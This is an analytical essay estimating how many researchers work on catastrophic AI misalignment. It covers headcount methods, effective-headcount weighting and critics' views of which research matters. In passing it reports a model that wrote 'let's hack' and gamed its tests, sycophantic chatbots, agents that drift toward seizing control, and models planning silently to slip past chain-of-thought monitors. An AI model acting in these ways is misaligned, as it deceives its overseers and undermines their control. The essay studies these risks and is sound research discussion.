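# How much AI alignment work targets catastrophic failure, and how many people effectively do it

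## What the dispute is about

AI alignment is the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want, which is roughly how the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines it in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022). AI safety is a broader label that also covers testing systems for dangerous abilities, containing them and writing AI policy. Published counts of people working under either label range from several hundred to a few thousand. People inside the field give estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more for how many of those counted are helping to prevent a catastrophe.

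Much of the disagreement is about how far to count work that may only indirectly help prevent an AI catastrophe. For example, a company might employ eight people to stop its chatbot from giving offensive answers. They collect bad replies, pay raters to mark better ones, retrain the model on the ratings and test it again before each release. Someone surveying the field might count them as eight alignment researchers because the team's web page uses the word "alignment". Counting all eight as people preventing a catastrophe seems generous, since offensive answers mostly just embarrass the company. But excluding them entirely seems too quick, because they may be refining the same training methods that someone will later use on a far more capable system.

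### Why misalignment might be catastrophic

A misaligned system does things its designers did not want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, gives a common definition of alignment that covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. It adds that scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so current research deals in practice with behaviour alone. The chatbot team likewise works only on behaviour, while the fear of catastrophe is mainly about goals.

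Mild misalignment is already familiar. Developers who train a chatbot to say what users approve of can end up with one that panders to each user's opinions. In another case that Casper and Mindermann describe, an AI system looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. In both cases the developers rewarded something they could measure, and the system learned to produce that instead of what they intended.

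The discussion under Christiano's post contains a short version of the argument that stronger systems could do much worse. People set up an AI as an agent, which means that a computer executes its text output as commands and the AI chooses that output to bring about some outcome. Developers have limited control over which outcome that is. Taking over is an effective way to bring about many outcomes, including natural extensions of the ones that training rewarded. A useful agent with a slightly wrong goal could therefore tend towards seizing control, even if nobody designed it to want power. Agents are now ordinary products, so one can no longer object, as one could a few years ago, that people only ask chatbots questions.

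Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and causes irreversible harm on the scale of human disempowerment or extinction. Most of the worry concerns superintelligent AI, which would far exceed people at any intellectual work. Christiano puts the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20%. He doesn't argue for that figure in the post, and he grants that there is reasonable debate about the likelihood. Casper and Mindermann, writing in July 2026, see growing evidence of abilities that would contribute to a loss of control, such as evading oversight and conducting cyberattacks, but judge that current systems still lack what it would require. They also describe assessing this risk as more prediction than empirical science. Nobody can count the catastrophes a project has averted, so deciding whether to include its staff in a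 headcount depends on other arguments for its relevance.

### The kinds of work that carry the label

Researchers in the field do quite different things all day. The main kinds are:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Harmlessness tuning points the same machinery at offensive or dangerous replies, and is a typical case of product-level safety work: making a model on sale harmless, reliable or inoffensive for its present users.
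- Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Some developers use it to supplement their behavioural tests of a model's alignment.
- Scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. In one such method, debate, capable models argue against each other so that a weaker judge can pick out the better answer.
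- Evaluations, which measure what a model can do and what it tends to do. The categories in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) include tests of long autonomous tasks, of knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons, and of a model's awareness of its own situation.
- AI control, which consists of monitoring and restrictions that should hold even if the model is trying to get round them.
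- The science of misalignment, in which researchers study how models go wrong. Some of them deliberately train models to misbehave ("model organisms") so as to have specimens to examine.
- Theory, including agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are. Some theorists want an indefinitely scalable method, one meant to keep working however capable the AI becomes.

Incremental alignment work is a broader term that overlaps with the others on this list. It means improving the alignment of current and next-generation models in the hope that the methods, or the models themselves, will help align later ones. Whether this works depends on how well results on current models transfer to much more capable ones. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, says that RLHF works pretty well for current models but probably will not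 scale to superhuman ones, because it relies on human supervision and people will not be able to supervise such systems reliably.

Knowing a project's subfield isn't enough to judge how much the project helps. In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) points out that RLHF makes language models both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks, and that techniques for catching a model's mistakes will likely provide training data for stronger models. He defines alignment research as one end of a spectrum, with research that advances AI capabilities at the other. He places most machine learning research on neither side and calls it applications research, meaning work that improves performance in a narrow domain and is unlikely to generalise far. Because there is so much of it, he considers some popular comparisons between the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers very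 misleading.

### Effective headcount

A raw headcount is the number of people, or of full-time equivalents (FTEs), whose work has the label. One FTE is one person's full working time, so two people at half time make one. The effective headcount, which some people call the quality-adjusted headcount, weights each group before adding it in:

N_eff = Σ (h × r × q)

The sum runs over groups of researchers. For each group, h is its size in FTEs. The relevance weight, r, is the value of an hour of the group's work relative to an hour of work aimed directly at catastrophic misalignment. If r = 0.25, four hours of the group's work do as much good as one hour of the targeted work. Finally, q is the productivity of the group's members relative to that of a typical researcher.

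Suppose a company has 40 people making its current models better behaved, with r = 0.25 and q = 1. They add 40 × 0.25 × 1 = 10 to the effective headcount. A small institute has 5 people who work directly on keeping superintelligent systems aligned, with r = 1 and q = 2 because they are twice as productive as the typical researcher. They add 5 × 1 × 2 = 10. The raw headcount is 45 and the effective headcount is 20. The institute has a ninth of the people and accounts for half of the effective headcount.

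Multiplying the two weights has precedent. In explaining an estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Oliver Z multiplies ten times the relevance by ten times the ability to get a hundredfold gain in efficacy. Multiplication also compounds mistakes, so someone who sets both weights three times too high will overstate a group's contribution by a factor of nine.

None of these numbers is a measurement, and r is the one that people disagree about most. Here is the same example with only the relevance of the 40 company researchers changed:

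| r for the group of 40 | Their contribution | Contribution of the group of 5 | Effective headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The total changes fivefold even though the number of researchers and their productivity stay the same. The same thing happens with real figures. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) estimated about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety. If they all have typical productivity, an average r of 0.05 gives 30 effective researchers, and an average of 0.5 gives 300. So two people can agree completely about who works where, even if one says there are "a few dozen" effective researchers and the other says "a few hundred".

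In *PSA*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett listed the people they knew to be working on superintelligent alignment. The list amounted to little more than one or two organisations, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. A commenter replied that probably a few hundred people do direct alignment work. The larger number comes from including research on existing models, not from identifying hundreds of people the post had overlooked. Nguyen and Barnett had mostly classed that research as indirect or as an attempt to make current models behave well.

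Any list of that sort is the formula with r = 1 for everyone on it and r = 0 for everyone else. This is crude for the chatbot team, whose eight members add about a sixth of a researcher at r = 0.02 and four at r = 0.5. Their r would depend on what they do. If they write instructions telling the model to avoid certain subjects, it is hard to see what a later researcher could learn from that work. The case for counting them is much stronger if they work out how to keep a model honest when its raters cannot check the answer. Christiano singles out honesty as something likely to become harder and more important as AI systems grow smarter.

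The weight can be negative. Ngo observes that the harder people think alignment is, the more likely they are to regard most existing research as useless or harmful, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as an example. Casper and Mindermann warn of "safetywashing", where safety is the stated motive for work that brings no net safety benefit. They raise it when discussing scalable oversight, because methods for supervising very capable systems could also help developers build systems that people can't monitor.

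The formula is a way of keeping count, and it leaves out a lot. It adds groups together as if they worked in isolation, although a theorist's idea may be of little use until an empirical team tries it on a real model. It also covers only researchers, so it doesn't count a civil servant who gets a dangerous system delayed. But anyone who uses it to give a total has to state which groups they included and how much weight they gave each one.

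### What depends on the answer

Funders have to take a view on r, whether or not they write it down. Christiano's call for proposals in *AI alignment topics* limited funding to work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general, and that bears on irreversible effects on society's trajectory rather than short-term problems. A proposal from the chatbot team would struggle to meet the second condition. The effective headcount also matters to funders. Ten new researchers with r = 1 and q = 1 would increase it by a third if it is 30, but by only about 3% if it is 300. If additional researchers are worth less as a field grows, a donor who believes the smaller figure has much more reason to fund them. If that donor is wrong, they may take money away from useful experiments on current models.

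For someone choosing a job, h is 1, so the options differ only in r × q. An engineer might be a typical performer on a team training honest models but only a tenth as productive as the typical researcher if she did theory. If theory has r = 1, she does more good on the engineering team as long as its r is above 0.1. Two advisers who agree about her talents can therefore recommend different jobs if they disagree about whether the team's r is above 0.1.

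The public also reads these numbers, often with other harms in mind. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She refers to "safety-oriented roles", and her examples of harm include errors and damage to mental health. The eight people on the chatbot team clearly belong in her total, but they can add very little to an effective headcount for catastrophic misalignment. Christiano has a related worry about the word "alignment". If companies present very conservative, inoffensive chatbots as the great successes of alignment, users who find them irritating may turn against the whole field, including the part that is trying to prevent a takeover. Stephen Casper, replying to him, did not dispute that point but objected to the general idea that work on existential risk doesn't overlap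 with work on nearer problems.

### Four positions

Some people argue that almost nobody works on the hard problems. In their view, at most a few dozen people do research that, if successful, would keep a superintelligent system aligned, and r is close to zero for nearly everyone else. Defenders of incremental work hold that methods and lessons from current models will carry over to stronger ones well enough to justify giving that research substantial weight. Others say the usual lists are too short because they omit academics and industrial engineers who are solving parts of the same problem but never use the word "alignment". Still others argue that alignment work with commercial value should be discounted, since companies would pay for it anyway to sell their products.

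People can combine these. Someone might accept that RLHF research transfers to stronger models but still discount it heavily because they think it would have happened without any concern about catastrophe. Adding the academics raises h but does not settle what r they should get.

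## How the people working on AI safety have been counted

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so people who want a total have usually listed the organisations they know of and guessed how many staff at each do relevant work. Stephen McAleese used this method in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and arrived at about 600 technical FTEs. His separate list for policy, governance and advocacy came to about 500.

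### A list of organisations

McAleese found organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles a report. He then went through their team pages, their staff on LinkedIn and the research they had put out. The number he wrote down for each was "an intuitive guess based on this information". He also gave each organisation a founding year and a single category. The technical list has 70 organisations with 629 FTEs between them, and leaving out three that closed in 2024 brings this down to 604. Here are some of the rows:

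| Organisation | What it is | McAleese's category | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Evaluations | 50 |
| Anthropic | AI company | Interpretability | 40 |
| METR | Non-profit that tests AI systems | Evaluations | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | AI company | Miscellaneous | 30 |
| Goodfire | Interpretability company | Interpretability | 29 |
| OpenAI | AI company | Language model safety | 15 |
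| Redwood Research | Non-profit | AI control | 10 |
| Meta | AI company | Language model safety | 5 |
| CORAL | Theory group | Agent foundations | 2 |

More than half of the rows have five FTEs or fewer, and a few are one person. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have 90 FTEs between them, about 15% of the total. Agent foundations has eight. It had more until 2024, when the ten technical researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, came off McAleese's list. His non-technical list has five MIRI staff under advocacy. The largest row on that list is the European AI Office, with 50.

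The breakdown by category is rougher than the total because each organisation is assigned to only one category. For example, all 40 people counted at Anthropic are listed as interpretability researchers, although the company also has teams working on control, evaluations and scalable oversight.

McAleese fitted exponential curves to his estimates for 2010 to 2025 and found that the number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of FTEs by 21%. But he had no staff numbers for past years, so he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. His model therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015, but the model had about 50, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. If the early estimates are too high, the fitted growth rate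 for FTEs is too low. His own totals of 300 for 2022 and 600 for 2025 imply growth of about 26% a year.

### What readers found wrong with it

One reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, was on the list twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese replaced the two rows with a single row of 30, and the active total fell from 620 to 604. This error matters much less than the other complaints, which were about whom he had counted.

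Some of McAleese's counts are probably too high. He counted 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre. A staff member there commented on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to governing transformative AI, while the rest covered ethics and the humanities more broadly. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each organisation to include and might have guessed too high in some cases.

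An academic working on technical safety made the opposite complaint. They thought the post really measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations" and so missed many people elsewhere who did the same work under another name. They suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at American university programmes in "Responsible AI". McAleese agreed, and gave the example of someone who considers themselves a language model researcher and divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. His total leaves that person out even though they contribute to the field.

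Another reader estimated the undercount from McAleese's past revisions. In 2022 McAleese put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, but by 2025 he had raised his figure for 2016 to above 100. The reader argued that McAleese keeps discovering people who had already been in the field for years, so he must be missing a similar group today. On this reasoning, the true figure for 2025 is 50–100% higher than his count, or between 900 and 1,200.

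I think the direction is right but the size is doubtful. McAleese did add organisations, but he also changed how he estimated their size in past years. In 2022 he assumed that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily. In 2025 he used its present size for all its past years, which would have raised the figure for 2016 even if he had found nobody new.

### Safety teams inside the companies

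Readers were most surprised by the rows for the large companies. One asked how Anthropic and Google DeepMind could have so few safety researchers, and another thought that Google DeepMind's team alone had more than 40. McAleese answered that he had counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and had estimated their size from research agendas and publications. He added that he could have underestimated companies that were growing quickly. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, including ones for trust and safety and for model welfare. If McAleese's 40 people were spread over all 13, each team would have about three, so either he left out several teams or his figure is too low.

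Olson counted many more people in March 2026. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, reports that she found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. The summary puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. It also notes that Olson did not define "safety", and that alignment research, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs.

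The count for OpenAI depends heavily on the definition used. McAleese gives it 15 technical FTEs, less than a tenth of the 200. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a similar figure. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and that only about 16 of them were left by August 2024. OpenAI may have hired more since then, but much of the gap between 16 and 200 is probably due to differences in who is counted.

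The choice also greatly changes the field's total. Replacing McAleese's 85 FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with Olson's 373 would raise McAleese's technical count from 604 to 892, though some of the people added would be doing policy or moderation.

The *Shallow Review* puts safety teams at less than 5% of all staff at the highest of five companies and less than 1% at the lowest. Percentages like these are harder to interpret than numbers of people, because a company that hires many salespeople lowers its percentage without losing any safety researchers. Mentat notes that, three days after Olson's column, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce within the year.

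Publications are no better a guide to how a company divides its effort. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* objected that the leading companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, while many still publish commercially useful safety work. If so, safety makes up a larger share of their papers than of their research.

### Counting papers instead of people

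Papers are more useful for finding academics whom a list of organisations leaves out. In 2026 a group of researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences. They sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes. The safety class covered work on frontier AI and misalignment. A second class covered truthfulness, reliability and explaining models' decisions, a third covered ethics and fairness, and everything else went into general capabilities. The safety class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total.

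| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Safety papers increased more than fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, while McAleese's figure for technical FTEs only doubled. Most of the increase seems to have come from outside the organisations that people usually list. The researchers searched the full text of the safety papers for affiliations with known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, or acknowledgements of them. They found a link for five of the nine papers from 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. They estimate that the search missed around 10% of affiliations, which would not change the result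 much.

McAleese's total of 604 people at safety organisations can't be scaled up to the whole field using paper counts. Those organisations are behind 150 of the 954 papers, which would imply a field of about 3,800 people. But many academics write one safety paper among several on other subjects, and so count for much less than one FTE each. Staff at safety organisations also publish much of their work as reports, preprints and blog posts, which aren't included in conference counts. And a change of vocabulary could account for some of the growth, since a classifier that uses only abstracts may count familiar work as safety research when it is described in safety terms.

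The subfields are very uneven:

- Interpretability has 657 papers and alignment training has 457.
- Adversarial robustness, which concerns models' resistance to inputs designed to fool them, has 298. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 286.
- Scalable oversight has 164.
- Scheming and deception has 34, agent foundations 27, control 9 and model organisms 5.

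The four largest subfields account for 73% of the safety papers, but a subfield with few conference papers can still be active. The *Shallow Review* lists 22 papers and posts on control from a single year, compared with nine conference papers on control in eight years.

The researchers also had the language model score how central safety was to each paper, on a seven-point scale. They wanted to score relevance to existential risk too, but didn't because they found that language models judge it poorly and that even people's judgments can contradict one another. A paper on stopping users from extracting rude jokes could therefore be rated as entirely about safety and have an r close to zero for catastrophic misalignment.

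### Estimates for each line of research

The *Shallow Review* comes closer to showing what people work on. Its authors divided technical safety into about 70 research agendas and estimated the FTEs for most of them. They are not specialists in most of these areas and spent only about two hours on each entry, so many of the ranges are wide:

| Agenda | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment: adjusting models by optimising their outputs | More than 500 "in some sense" |
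| Reverse engineering the computations inside models | 100–200 |
| Safeguards: filters and monitors around a model in use | More than 100 |
| Tests for scheming, where a model hides its aims from its overseers | 30–60 |
| AI control | 5–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation: using weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 |
| Natural abstractions: a theory of how minds form concepts | 1–10 |
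| The learning-theoretic agenda: a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 |

The lower ends of all the ranges add up to roughly 1,600 FTEs, far above McAleese's 604. Some of that total is double counting, because the same person can appear under several agendas. But iterative alignment alone accounts for 500, and most of those people work in the teams that turn a company's raw model into a product. McAleese counts only 90 FTEs at the four large companies, so he must have left out most of these people. He would probably have left out the eight-person chatbot team too.

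The theoretical agendas are much smaller. The eight with an estimate, including work on natural abstractions and on keeping AI systems correctable, total between 14 and 73 FTEs. The review gives no figure for its general agent foundations entry, so the true range is somewhat higher. Someone who thinks only this kind of theory could keep a superintelligent system aligned would get a count of a few dozen from this review, while others would get well over a thousand.

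### Using a raw count

A raw count is most useful for tracking the field over time, provided that the counting rules stay the same from year to year. McAleese's lists leave little doubt that more people work at safety organisations than in 2022, but they don't measure how much the effective headcount has grown. If the 300 technical FTEs of 2022 had an average r of 0.25, and the 300 who joined by 2025 have an average of 0.05, then with equal productivity the effective headcount grew by 20%, from 75 to 90, while the raw count doubled. If the two averages were swapped, the effective headcount would have grown from 15 to 90.

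The total also doesn't show whether there are enough people. When a reader compared the field with the far larger number of people working on climate change, McAleese replied that one could pick almost any comparison, from the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000 people, to Newton working out the law of gravitation alone. He thought the Human Genome Project, with around 3,000 researchers, was a fairer parallel, though he got that figure from ChatGPT. This comparison suggests that a few thousand talented people can solve a major technical problem if they are all working on it.

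Critics dispute whether the people in these counts are working on catastrophic failure. One commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* thought the companies' share of safety research was very unlikely to matter, because none of them was doing safety work that could prevent a catastrophe. On this view, r is zero at every company, so a better estimate of h would make no difference.

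## The case that almost nobody works on the hard problems

Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett wrote *PSA* after a conversation with someone who assumed that a large part of the AI safety community was working out how to align superintelligent AI. They thought this was a common mistake, so they listed everyone they knew of who was doing it:

- The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group pursuing a research bet by Paul Christiano.
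- "Probably" Sequent, an organisation that had gone public the day before.
- Parts of Google DeepMind, namely its agent foundations work and some of its work on debate.
- Scattered people who work at universities or on their own, some of them around Berkeley.

The list ends with a pair of question marks.

Nguyen and Barnett class most other safety work as indirect, including capability evaluations, risk assessments, control, policy and demonstrations. They also include research on understanding misalignment, but say perhaps it should count in part. They think some "production alignment", their term for making current models behave well, might help with the harder problem. Their example is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

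Nguyen and Barnett changed the post's original, blunter title because they decided it was unnecessarily provocative. The original probably lacked the words "directly" and "superintelligent", since one reader quotes it that way. Nguyen and Barnett added that much of the community's other work, and maybe all, ultimately aims at a future in which superintelligent AI is aligned. They were not calling anyone's choice of work a mistake. Both work on AI safety, but not on alignment.

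So the post doesn't claim that r is zero for everyone it leaves out. Its list implies an effective headcount of a few dozen only if indirect work and work on current models contribute very little. The post doesn't argue this, but some of its commenters and several earlier writers do.

How many people work on "superintelligent alignment" also depends on what the term means. One commenter pointed out that it could mean finding a method that scales indefinitely, or one that only has to work for the earliest superintelligent systems. The commenter thought that aligning the earliest systems might be much easier and still be enough, provided those systems have time to work out how to align their successors. People who improve today's methods can more plausibly claim to be helping align those early systems than to be helping find an indefinitely scalable method.

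### Why success on current models might count for little

Four claims together make the case for giving work on current models almost no weight:

1. Developers train models on human judgments of their output, and this stops working once people can't judge the output.
2. Some of the methods that work now depend on the model being weak.
3. An AI's abilities may suddenly outgrow its alignment, so good behaviour beforehand is poor evidence of good behaviour afterwards.
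4. A superintelligent system's first serious failure could be irreversible, so nobody can perfect the methods by trial and error on the real thing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner illustrated the loss of supervision in his 2023 essay with an imaginary model called GPT-7. A business owner asks it for help, and it proposes a long series of actions and a lot of code. The owner can't follow the plan well enough to tell whether it breaks any laws, and raters couldn't either. Aschenbrenner chose this example because it requires no belief in an AI takeover. He worried more about a case in which GPT-7 designs a far more advanced AI, in hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and includes its own method for keeping the new system aligned. People could ask GPT-7 whether the method works, but they couldn't tell whether its answer was honest.

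The claim about weak models comes from a commenter on *PSA* who was trying to reconstruct why someone would leave so many researchers off the list. The commenter suggested that people who want to align current systems will take the easiest gains first, and that those tend to come from methods that wouldn't work on a stronger model. For example, a monitor that reads the chain of thought can catch a model that has to write down its plans in order to carry them out, but it would catch far less if the model could plan silently. The commenter wasn't sure how much of this to believe, and even if the tendency is real, it doesn't follow that any particular method will fail.

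Nate Soares of MIRI expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to generalise far beyond its training, and that its alignment will not generalise nearly as well. He calls this a "sharp left turn", and it is central to his *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He compares it to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but they became vastly more capable, largely by accumulating knowledge in their culture, and invented birth control.

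Soares argues that AI systems will gain many of their abilities outside training, just as people get many of theirs from textbooks and not from their genes. Training would then do nothing to align a system as it acquired those abilities. This is his answer to the possible objection that good behavior should keep pace with ability because each step of training improves both a little.

Some of Soares's opponents said they would change their minds if language models turned out to be oddly bad at ethical questions. He answered that his view doesn't predict this, or much advance evidence beyond what people already had in 2022. This makes the view hard to refute with good results from current models, and also hard to confirm, because those models would look much the same if no sharp left turn were coming.

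Commenters on *PSA* used the history of technology to argue about trial and error. One noted that people invented canning about 50 years before germ theory explained it, and steam engines about 100 years before thermodynamics. Another replied that theory lets people get something right on the first attempt. Without germ theory, a person might not think to boil the can until some food had spoiled. Society could usually recover from inventors' mistakes, even when people died, as five did in an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory. A third commenter accepted that theory without experiments has a poor record, but said that experimenting on superintelligent AI means building "the thing that kills us".

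The last two claims depend on how abruptly AI improves. If each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the one before, developers can test their methods on it and fix what goes wrong before the stakes become much higher. A sudden jump would make the case for ignoring current models much stronger. A shortage of time could have a similar effect. A commenter restating Soares's view explained that even if the more capable systems were easier to understand, researchers would face a new problem and have little time to solve it before the technology spread and someone accidentally caused a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner, who is much less pessimistic than Soares, thought it plausible that AI could go from human level to vastly superhuman in under a year once it automates AI research.

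### Soares's survey of plans

Soares went through more than a dozen proposals and asked whether each would solve the problem of the sharp left turn if it achieved its own aims. He wrote most of his replies as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and apologised in advance for getting some of them wrong. He didn't require that a plan be likely to succeed. For example, he doubted the key hypothesis of natural abstractions, John Wentworth's theory that different minds arrive at similar concepts, but he approved of it because it could help people identify and select an AI's goals.

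Most proposals failed this test. One proposal was to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares said nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system directed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible. Truth is much harder to specify than diamond, so in his view the plan assumes the hard part is already solved.

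Soares had a similar objection to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which ARC was then promoting. ELK aims to get an AI to reveal what it knows, and in the version he discussed, developers train a second system to report what the first is thinking. He expected the first system's concepts to become unintelligible to the second just as the first's abilities began to grow rapidly. If the second system could still understand the first, it would have to be very capable too, and developers would need some way to keep it honest.

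Soares was kinder to interpretability and wanted more of it. But he thought it could solve the whole problem only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, the AI's design made it possible to aim the system at a chosen goal, and people understood the system well enough to do so. He doubted all three conditions would be met, and thought most interpretability researchers were aiming for something much more modest.

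A footnote gives his tally:

| Verdict | Number of approaches |
|---|---|
| Attacks part of the hard problem, with MIRI's support | About 3 |
| Could help with it if wildly successful | 1, or 2 including very ambitious interpretability |
| Might make AI slightly safer if other work solves the hard problem | About 2 |
| Assumes the problem away or tries to avoid it | 9 or more |

By this count, between a quarter and a third of the approaches address the hard problem. The proportion of researchers working on it is much lower, because they aren't spread evenly across the approaches. Soares mentioned three to six people doing the kind of research MIRI supports, and said nobody was spending much time on natural abstractions. He thought most newcomers ended up studying features of current systems that had little to do with the real difficulty. He said some were doing capabilities work with "a thin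 veneer of alignment research".

He summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". He thinks the problem is only normally hard, and he is pessimistic because so few people are trying to solve it. He would have been more hopeful if two hundred people had been pursuing a hundred fairly independent approaches, even if he expected each to fail.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked on truthful AI, replied that the project was never meant to solve the hard part. He hoped it would build useful institutions and attract talented people who wouldn't otherwise have thought about alignment. He agreed that more people should aim at the central problems, but he couldn't yet see them clearly and feared that if he started too early, his work would miss the point. So he preferred to build up related knowledge and return to the central problems from time to time.

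According to this reply, Soares describes the project correctly, but the project may still help. Soares asked what each plan would solve if it succeeded. A project can fail that test and still have an r well above zero if it trains someone or produces knowledge that a later researcher needs.

### Who is left on the list

Aschenbrenner agreed that very few people were working on the core problem, but for different reasons. He accepted a figure of about 300 alignment researchers, against perhaps 100,000 or more people in machine learning. He put the relevant teams at about 7 people at OpenAI, 10–20 at DeepMind and 20–30 at Anthropic, or 37–57 in total. He didn't think most of the research he saw, inside or outside those teams, included a plan for solving the problem within five years.

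But Aschenbrenner was optimistic about the problem itself. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 20 years at about 5%, and thought a large, well-funded effort could solve alignment. He regarded alignment as a machine learning problem, and pointed out that progress in deep learning had come more from experiments, intuition and "dumb hacks" than from theory. One of the few results that excited him was a method for detecting, without human labels, whether a model is being honest. The researchers had picked an approach that might work on superhuman systems and tested it on existing ones. So in his view, an experiment on a current model could be the right sort of work.

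The critics therefore disagree about whom to count:

| Line of work | Soares (2022) | Aschenbrenner (2023) | *PSA* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's theoretical work | Assumes the hard problem away (he discussed only ELK) | Very sceptical that mathematical proofs will align deep learning systems | First on the list |
| Agent foundations | Attacks part of the problem | Very sceptical of work so far removed from real models | On the list |
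| Scalable oversight, including debate | Not discussed | The closest thing to a plausible plan, but should be a fallback | Some of Google DeepMind's debate work is on the list |
| Interpretability | A small help now, but a very ambitious version would count | Unlikely to be ready if AGI comes soon | Not on the list |

No row has approval in every column, partly because the critics are judging different things. Nguyen and Barnett list people who are trying to align superintelligent AI, whether or not they are likely to succeed, whereas Aschenbrenner also asks whether an approach will work in time. He could agree that ARC is aiming at the right problem and still expect little from it. Soares's disagreement with *PSA* over ARC is harder to explain this way, since he too was asking what the work was aimed at. But ARC's research has moved on since ELK, so he might judge it differently now.

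The critics could be right about how few people do useful work even if they disagree about who those people are. Suppose 100 equally productive researchers are split evenly between four approaches, and exactly one approach will turn out to matter. The effective headcount is then 25, and four critics could each favour a different approach and all be right about that number. But someone who doesn't know which critic is right should give each approach an r of 0.25, rather than giving one approach 1 and the rest 0. The same uncertainty is also a reason not to give an r of 0 to research that none of the critics likes.

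Readers of *PSA* also pointed out people it had left out. Members of CORAL and AE Studio wrote that they work on alignment, and others asked about MIRI, Softmax, Owain Evans's research group and the teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of these groups would add few people to the count, but the company teams could raise it substantially.

Other readers thought the list was inconsistent. One asked why it included ARC, which they described as doing a speculative version of interpretability, but nobody building on existing interpretability methods. Another asked why it included debate, which they said clearly doesn't scale indefinitely and only produces a reward to train on. Nguyen and Barnett had already said they weren't confident about where to draw the line. These objections make their list a poor basis for an exact number, but they don't refute the claim that few people work on methods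 meant for superintelligent systems.

### Why researchers might drift towards easy problems

If the critics are right, hundreds of people who say they want to prevent a catastrophe are working on the wrong things. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) tries to explain how this could happen. He compares alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth calls working on problems because they are easy "streetlighting."

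Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice and Bob are new to the field. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some modest results. He feels he is making progress, and funders can see he has produced something, so he stays. Wentworth thinks Bob has contributed nothing to the problems most likely to decide whether humanity survives, but such contributions are much harder to measure than results.

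This effect could be strong. Suppose 50 newcomers choose hard problems and 50 choose easy ones, and each year 20% of those on hard problems stay, compared with 80% of those on easy ones. After two years, 2 people remain on hard problems and 32 on easy ones, so only about 6% of those left work on hard problems, even though the newcomers were evenly divided.

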